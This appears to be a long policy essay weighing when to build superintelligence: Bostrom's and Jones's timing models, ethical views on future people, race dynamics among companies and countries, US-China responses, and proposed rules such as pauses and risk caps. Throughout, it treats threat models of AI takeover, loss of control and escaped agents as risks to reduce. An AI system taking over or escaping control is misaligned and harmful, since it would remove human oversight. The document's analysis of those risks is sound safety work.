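The model also gives a reason to prefer more time, which lets people spend less on safety each year and still end up safer. If the danger is five years away, the best policy is to spend 16.9% of output a year, which leaves a risk of 0.78%. If it is 20 years away, the best policy is to spend 10.2% a year, which leaves a risk of 0.62%. But Jones assumes that a dollar buys as much safety in an early year as in a late one, whereas Amodei and Bostrom expect late research to achieve more.

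### Whether later years count for less

Jones's planner cares slightly less about later years. In Bostrom's timing models, this choice can make the best launch date earlier or later. Bostrom means pure time preference, which is caring less about something only because it comes later. He counts the chance of dying before then separately.

If life after a successful launch would be no better than life now, discounting makes waiting more attractive. The gain is then only extra years, most of them centuries away, so people who discount the future have less reason to risk the years they have. But if life would be much better, waiting also delays the improvement, which gives the same people a reason to launch sooner. The table applies Bostrom's formula to a system that starts with a 50% risk and assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

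| Life after a successful launch | Best wait with no discounting | Best wait if each year counts 3% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Without discounting, the quality of life after the launch hardly affects the launch date, because 1,400 extra years outweigh everything else. With discounting, a higher quality of life after the launch can cut the wait by more than half.

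People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 for years of life from health economics, much lower than the curvatures economists use for income. At that value, a person would risk death for a doubled life only if the chance of dying were below 40%, compared with 50% if there were no curvature. This makes Bostrom's planner somewhat more patient but doesn't change his general conclusion.

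Some people postpone unpleasant things in a way that a constant discount rate can't describe. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. People who feel this way about superintelligence could set a date for it and then postpone it every time the date arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single company or an international body in full control of the date might keep postponing.

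### Priority for the worst off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom finds that this view favours an earlier launch, because it gives more weight to the poor, the sick and the old, who should want one sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people have more time to wait, but he concludes that this doesn't cancel the effect because people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average.

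The result depends on who counts as badly off. In the earlier example, the 80-year-old has eight years left and the 20-year-old has 55, and each would gain 20 more years from a successful launch. If all years count equally, the pair should accept a risk of up to 39%. If the older person's years count double, because that person has so few left, the limit rises to 46%.

But someone might hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and later years add little. If years after 70 count for nothing, the 20-year-old in the example already expects to get everything that matters, and the pair should accept no risk for the sake of longer lives. A better quality of life could still justify some risk, but the best launch date would be much later.

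Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He thinks extra years look unattractive in old age because they now come with illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which a successful launch might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not settle whether a young person should bear a large risk so that an old one can live longer.

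### People who do not exist yet

All of Bostrom's 2026 calculations are based on the person-affecting view, so they count only people alive now. The impersonal view also counts the future lives that extinction would prevent, and there could be an enormous number of them.

Bostrom made the best-known case for the impersonal view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He supposed that people could one day live around the stars of the local supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives.

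The loss from delay is a weaker reason to hurry than it sounds, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can delay technology only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of it, and a one-point rise in the chance of extinction also loses 1% of it on average. Bostrom therefore concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

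By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. On the person-affecting view, with a starting risk of 20%, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about two percentage points at Bostrom's death rate, or 0.6 points at the real one. The required reductions differ by a factor of millions, although both views use the same facts.

The impersonal view does not always favour delay, because other disasters could happen in the meantime. A year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than the 0.001% annual existential risk that Toby Ord attributes to nuclear war. That is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion bar but only 1/600 of 0.6 percentage points. On this view, the serious reasons to hurry are other dangers and the chance that a delay makes AI itself riskier, while postponing cures by a year hardly counts.

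One of Jones's results seems to conflict with this. In his model with infinite income and a curvature of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example without that growth, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. But his planner has to choose AI now or never. If he allowed for delay, a planner who cares about the far future could wait until AI was safer, and nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives.

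### Why Bostrom's two papers agree

The 2003 paper favours safety almost regardless of delay, and the 2026 paper often favours an early launch. They don't contradict each other, because they count different people. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that someone who cares only about people alive now would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive, and should therefore put more weight on speed. The 2026 paper calculates that balance.

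When Bostrom published the newer paper on the forum LessWrong, he said his planned analysis of the impersonal view "might never get done" and advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He told critics there that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one faction in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have some influence.

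Most people probably hold a view between the two, in which they care about their own lives but would also be sorry if humanity ended. Suppose people alive now value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as some number of extra years of their own lives. Someone who would give up their remaining 40 years so that humanity could continue values its survival at 40 years or more. The table adds this value to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching.

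| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Highest acceptable risk if a launch adds 20 years | If life after a launch lasts 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 97% |
| 40 | 20% | 94% |
| 1,400 | 1.4% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 12% |

If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, even a moderate concern for humanity's future sharply lowers the acceptable risk. If it adds more than a thousand years, only a very strong concern has that effect. So the risk people would accept depends both on how much they care about the future and on whether they think AI will make rejuvenation possible.

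### Objections to the narrower view

Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that Bostrom leaves out much of what people alive now want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit said Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery leaves the decision to a planner who ignores the patient's preferences.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had already discussed concern for relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out because old people who love their grandchildren would wait longer and young people who love their grandparents would hurry. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, replies that this covers only people alive today. Haggstrom also cares about future generations, a concern the calculation leaves out.

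Oliver Habryka made a harsher criticism on LessWrong. He compared the person-affecting view to the attitude of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing other people to do it. He also said that the choice of ethical theory settles the answer in advance, because if only people alive now matter, and only AI can make them live much longer, of course they should gamble almost everything on AI.

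Bostrom replied that governments consider an even narrower range of interests. He said they give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners alive today. They spend much more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they leave debts to later generations. He added that his older papers on the far future are even further from how governments behave, and that it is normal in philosophy to work out what a view implies without endorsing it.

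Habryka pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. He is right that Bostrom's calculation assumes indifference to whether future people exist, which is different from caring less about them than about present people. But Bostrom is right that his critics can't use ordinary politics to support the impersonal view. The spending he describes suggests that people put some value on the distant future, though much less than *Astronomical Waste* would require.

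Another reader raised the danger that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. This matters even if only people alive today count, and long lives would make it worse. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. A second reader replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did everything better. The first answered that the wish to dominate others is not about economics. Nobody knows how likely such an outcome is.

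### Who may accept the risk for others

Each of these calculations gives a limit on the risk that someone choosing for everyone should accept. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and would reject even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to tell them they have misunderstood their own interests. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

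Haggstrom offers no survey to support his guess about how people would answer. The September poll of American adults had no question about what risk they would accept, or in return for what. People also accept risks for themselves that they would refuse to impose on others, so their answers about their own lives might not show what risks they would let a company impose.

If the majority leaned old, a vote could impose a risk that most young people would be right to refuse, since old people could rationally accept much larger risks. Children can't give informed consent, and people who don't yet exist can't vote. A majority vote would therefore still need a rule to protect these groups, such as a cap on the risk a majority could accept.

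A few companies and governments now decide how much risk to take, and their gamble differs from everyone else's. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain a disproportionate share of the profit and glory, but would share the losses equally with everyone else if it failed. Jones thinks that AI companies' decisions affect others so much that, without some intervention, the outcome is almost certainly worse than it could be. This problem would remain even if the companies' leaders valued income, years of life and future people exactly as the public does.

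## What happens when one developer or country slows down alone

A company that speeds up gains on its rivals, while everyone shares the extra danger. Each company may therefore want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first. The same reasoning applies to countries, and it is the main objection to a slowdown that only some companies or countries join.

### The race as a payoff table

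*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing, then argues against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every mental task. The usual case has two countries each choosing whether to race towards it. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
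| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A again does better by racing (2 instead of 0), so a country that slows down alone risks its worst outcome. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

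The result depends on how dangerous a race is. Suppose each country would rather lose than have both race, so that the payoffs of 2 for both racing become −1. If one country is determined to race, the other then does best by slowing down, so each has a reason to look determined, hoping the other will give way. People who agree that two countries are rivals can still disagree about which of these games they are playing.

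### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus s, builds AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

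Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how able anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

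s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

Teams take full precautions if μ is larger than e × n. They take less care when there are more teams, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. They take more care when μ is larger, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, dropping every precaution raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest.

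| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, having more teams makes it more likely that the winner is strong and therefore careful. With the importance of ability (μ) set at 5 and enmity between teams at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

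Today's companies publish benchmark scores, so they are closest to the last column. Secrecy would be a poor remedy, because rivals that hide their progress from each other cannot check whether an agreement is being kept. The model leaves out agreements, so it includes the danger of openness but not this benefit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

### Why a company may race at a loss

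*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that whoever builds AGI has an 80% chance of a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 600. The expected value of building it is 80 − 120, or −40. But a firm that quits while the others carry on still faces the expected loss of 120 and gives up its chance of the prize. So each firm stays in the race, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China.

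This may explain why executives warn about AI and build it anyway. It also gives them an honest reason to ask for rules, since a rule that binds everyone changes what their rivals do. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving cautiously should also make its competitors slow down. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect.

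Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety. A limit on chips might therefore help in a race among many companies but do harm in a race between two or three.

### What one company's restraint achieves

In these models the danger comes from whoever wins, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe can start at any company. Three companies each choose how much compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it.

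Each company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future (0.25%). κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (0.5). With three companies, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A rule that slowed all three together would leave their odds unchanged, so the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25% a month. The companies would therefore find a much longer delay worthwhile as a group than any of them would choose alone.

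| Situation | Time to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| One of three slows sharply | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |
| All follow one rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow one rule, with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

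When one company slows as much as the common rule would require, its rivals cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls, but only 27% as much as it would if everyone followed the rule. It would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react, and to about 68% if they put all their compute except the 5% for safety into research. The company's restraint would raise the total risk only if each rival became about 50% more dangerous.

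Gan's model assumes that companies are equally careful, which favours this result, and the 75% is also an assumption. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Because Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, the model cannot show how strong the real competition is. The 69-month figure does not account for customers or for patients waiting for cures.

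Better safety techniques help less than expected because companies respond by racing faster. In most of Gan's cases, the faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove the reason to race, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published.

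### The argument against slowing alone

Opponents of a one-sided slowdown usually have a less careful rival in mind, most often China. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The rival will not slow down when the leader does.
2. The rival can overtake the leader before the slowdown ends.
3. The rival would build or use advanced AI more dangerously.
4. Whoever gets there first decides what happens to everyone else.

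If all four hold, slowing down alone can make the outcome worse. Whether it does depends on the odds. Let a be the chance of disaster if the leader keeps going at full speed, and b the chance if it slows down and stays ahead. Let c be the chance if the rival overtakes it. Disaster here includes lasting rule by a hostile government as well as loss of control. Slowing down is better if the chance that it lets the rival overtake is below

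(a − b) / (c − b)

Suppose slowing down cuts the risk from the leader's own AI from 15% to 10%, and a win for the rival carries a 60% risk. The leader should then slow down if doing so adds less than a 10% chance of being overtaken. If a rival's win carries only a 30% risk, the limit is 25%. But if slowing down cuts the leader's risk only from 15% to 14.9%, even a 1% added chance of being overtaken is too much in either case. So settling the argument about China requires knowing how much safer a slowdown makes the leader's own AI.

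### How large the American lead is

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, put the American lead in capability at four to eight months in August 2026. But much of China's progress comes from copying American models by distillation and using algorithms Americans discovered. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

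These estimates imply that China would advance at about half the present American pace if it had nothing new to copy. The United States could then halve its pace and keep about the same lead. With the range of four to eight months, it would need between a third and two thirds of its present pace to do so.

This rough calculation rests on the judgement of one group, which favours pacing. China's progress would speed up as it added chips and used its own models for research. It could also still copy some American progress, but copying alone would not put it ahead. The evidence makes it unlikely that China would overtake the United States if American progress slowed for a few months, but it does not support the same conclusion about a pause of several years. The AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, whereas an international agreement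 could gain years or even decades.

A country that slows down now can also use up its lead too early, leaving less time to slow down later, when the models are more dangerous and researchers have more to learn from them. The AI Futures Project expects risk to be greatest late in the race, but its members disagree about whether the United States should already slow down sharply.

A leader gains less from moving fast if rivals can steal its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five is enough to stop the best-resourced governments. If the United States raced to a much stronger model, China might steal it soon after. The AI Futures Project suggests that developing AI more slowly while improving security quickly could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

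Amodei accepts the second premise as a limit on how far to slow down. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against theft, so that American companies can slow down and keep their lead. These measures make it harder for China to overtake them, but may also make China less willing to slow down.

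### Whether the rival would race, and what winning brings

The models give some reason to think that rivals would respond to a slowdown. In Gan's model, if there are only two racers and one slows down a little, the other always does too, because it has less to gain from extra speed. With three or more, the rivals may speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what they would have anyway. Governments may not behave like Gan's companies, though, and a government that distrusts its rival may not believe the rival has slowed down.

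It is also unclear whether China would be less careful. Its government says that people must stay in control of AI, but such statements are little evidence of how Chinese companies test their models. Safer technology would not remove the separate fear that an authoritarian state would use AI to dominate others. People who fear domination most will accept more risk of an accident in order to win.

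The fourth premise is that the winner takes everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model that favours speed, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, arguing that a country may need to be many levels ahead to dominate others, and that rivals can copy, steal or sabotage before the gap grows that large. Recursive self-improvement could open such a gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, and a country cannot dominate others with AI it does not control.

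If a lead of a few months is not decisive, the leader has less reason to fear losing it and the rival has less reason to race. Both governments would then have more room to slow down than Aschenbrenner thinks.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the racers' assumptions at first and ask whether racing would still serve a country's own interests. They list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe, which for them means at least 100 million deaths or something equally bad:

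- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- People misuse AI that does what they want.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors do.

Technical work on AI's goals addresses only the first of these. Addressing the others depends partly on laws, diplomacy and changes in behaviour, which take time. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for instance by making it easier to find an enemy's submarines. Each side might then worry about losing its weapons in a first strike and keep them readier to launch. In a race, diplomats would have less time to negotiate about this.

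They also point out that many safety methods work only if developers are able to stop. A test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use if the company will release the model anyway. Racing therefore weakens the safety research that developers rely on.

For these reasons they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive lead is hard to get. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. But with these numbers, racing still never does worse than slowing down. Both choices give 3 if the rival slows down, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and slowing down gives 0.

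Their conclusion therefore depends on whether slowing down changes what the rival does. Suppose a rival is 90% likely to race if we race. With the original payoffs, slowing down is better only if it lowers that chance below 27%, while with their revised payoffs, lowering it below 60% is enough. They warn that the exact numbers mean little, but the higher threshold shows that their arguments strengthen the case for restraint, though they do not settle the question. They do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

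They think this certainty is unrealistic. In 2025, they argued that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments invested little in the most advanced systems and many companies let anyone download their models. They cite a study that found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI. A country that races because it wrongly believes its rival is racing may give the rival a reason to start.

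Another proposal is for each state to threaten to sabotage any foreign project that comes too close to superintelligence, with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might gain time but could escalate, for example if a government attacked a data centre by mistake. The threats would also become less effective as better algorithms eventually let developers manage without large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that each side can verify.

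### How companies and governments answered Amodei

Amodei's call of 12 September 2026 tested these arguments. Some of his main competitors backed him within days. According to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Microsoft head Satya Nadella also supported him.

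OpenAI had said days earlier that it would support international rules on when development should slow or stop. Altman added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Under Gan's assumptions, one large company staying outside an agreement would greatly reduce, but not eliminate, what the others could achieve.

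President Trump refused the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay there. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. This is the strongest form of the fourth premise. He also called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax".

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would shut out newer rivals. He said companies frightened by their own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. They could, but Gan's results suggest why a company might want a rule that also binds its rivals. A company that slows alone loses ground and gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Sacks's accusation may still be right, since a rule can both reduce danger and protect established companies.

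In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, while Democrat Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

Chinese state media saw the call as a plan to hold China back. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who described a "silent AI Cold War" and said American companies wanted to write the rules, protect their monopoly in advanced chips and keep China out of decisions. The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants tighter export controls. But his plan would also limit American companies, which a plan aimed only at China would not need to do.

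In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He therefore accepts part of the argument against slowing down alone and uses it to argue for a limited slowdown.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

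The US and Chinese governments had begun to talk despite these suspicions. Before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 25 September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

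China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The main difference was that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI.

Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and that China did too. At the White House, Xi instead called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He said this less than two weeks after Trump's refusal. Xi's statement weakens the claim that China's leaders don't care about losing control of AI, though it didn't commit them to anything.

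A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government. The Arabic news site Arab48 noted that the White House statement did not specify who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents it would be used for. The statement also did not limit how fast either country could develop AI, so each would still have to decide whether to slow down without knowing what the other would do.

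## Rules for slowing AI and what they would cost

To slow AI, a government has to tell companies what to change and check that they do it. Most proposals regulate compute, because auditors can more easily see how a company uses its chips than judge how dangerous its models are.

### Four ways to slow a company

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options that the US government could impose on its own companies.

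| Option | What companies would have to do | How auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Look for any work that trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of compute | Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Examine from inside the company how it uses its chips and what it publishes |
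| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research | Look at what the models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep the chance of existential catastrophe below about 1% per company per month | Several independent assessors estimate the risk, and the regulator averages their estimates |

The group would start with the pause because it needs almost no preparation. The government would later replace it with either the compute shares or the rule about older models, and then with the risk cap once it had assessors who could run it. The group wants strict limits in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

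Companies could get around some of these rules. Before a pause, they could stock up on data for later training. Under minimum shares, a company could have an outside firm generate training data with its models and count that as serving a customer. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

Regulators would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. The group would therefore require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and hand the results to its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. The group suggests starting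 with a 5% share and raising it once the rules work.

The rule about older models slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will go far could accept it without giving up much. The public would probably also have a new model for months before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one, giving outsiders time to find its dangers.

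The group likes the risk cap best because it limits danger directly. A company could keep moving fast if it made its models safer, for example by using designs whose reasoning people can read. But the cap depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

A risk cap of 1% a month is also very loose. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread evenly, is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident could end human control.

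In the group's example of the cap, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks a risk cap could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These figures are judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast this period would go and how hard it is to make AI safe.

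The example also leaves little room for a long slowdown. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the total risk would reach 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. For the total to be 40% after 30 months, each company's monthly risk would have to average about 0.6%.

### Promising both a limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator might want to promise that danger will stay below a ceiling and that the slowdown won't last long enough for a rival to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when the regulator can keep both promises, starting from the AI Futures Project's example.

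In this model, one company splits its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, in the same shares as in Gan's other models. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the state hazard and step hazard of every later AI model. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, because that figure reproduces the fall from 75% to 40%. That is about 64% a year, faster than most of the rates in Bostrom's examples.

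The calculation has five steps:

1. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% per company.
2. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would come within 11 days on average.
3. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is about 57.
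4. A company that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months altogether.
5. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so the company has 30 months.

Seventeen months fit into 30, but a company that spent all its compute on safety research would never build the final model, so Gan also needs a plan for doing both the research and the building.

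### Learn first, then replay

In Gan's plan, the company puts all its compute into safety research for a year and leaves its models as they are. It then develops them on the schedule it would have followed at full speed, exactly one year late.

The company's compute quadruples during the wait, so an eighth of it can then do the research that once took half. The rest can stay in safety research while the models improve. Without that growth, the delayed schedule would still need half the compute.

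The plan still achieves both promised results if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The chance of catastrophe under the plan is then 8%, up from 2% at the assumed productivity. The chance at full speed in the main scenario is 75%.

Although customers would get nothing for 30 months, Gan finds that they would lose only 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, because compute and quality grow so fast that most of that value comes late. At full speed, about 7% of the value comes in the first two years.

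A company could hardly survive 30 months without revenue unless a government paid its bills. A milder version is more realistic if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. The company studies safety for seven and a half months, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers lose about half of the services they would have received in the first two years and 4.1% of those over five years, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8%.

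Gan notes that the forecasting team Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, compared with 75% in the scenario. A lower starting risk doesn't change how productive the research has to be, as long as the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. If full speed carried a 15% risk, the plan that leaves an 8% risk in the main scenario would leave about 1%.

Gan's costs leave out people who die waiting for cures. If the final AI would have prevented half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 31 million deaths. But if a catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability from 15% to 1% would save more than a billion lives on average. On these assumptions the plan is clearly worthwhile, so the case for it depends on whether safety research works as well as Gan supposes.

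### If safety research works less well

The regulator has to set the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The table shows what the regulator could promise, depending on the lowest productivity it has to allow for.

| Lowest productivity, compared with Gan's assumption | Can the regulator promise both limits? | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
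|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Below 57% | No | None of the plans works | None of the plans works |

If safety research were less than 57% as productive, the company would need more than 30 months of it, even if it did nothing else. The regulator would then have to accept more danger or more delay. Under a rule that slowed the company just enough to stay below the ceiling, the delay would grow from 12 months to 25 if research were half as productive, and to 52 if it were a quarter as productive. A rival could overtake the company long before such a delay ended.

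Fixed shares of compute, by contrast, make the delay predictable but leave the danger uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. A rule that makes researchers use 21-month-old models raises it to about 92%. An early one-year pause would still lower it from 75% to about 70%, because the company would resume with more chips and get through the most dangerous stage faster. The pause result holds only if faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous.

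Gan also tested each rule under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moved the freed compute into safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points, the most of any rule, but raised it by 24 in the worst case. These results support the AI Futures Project's plan to begin with simple rules, even though the project considers the risk cap the best in theory.

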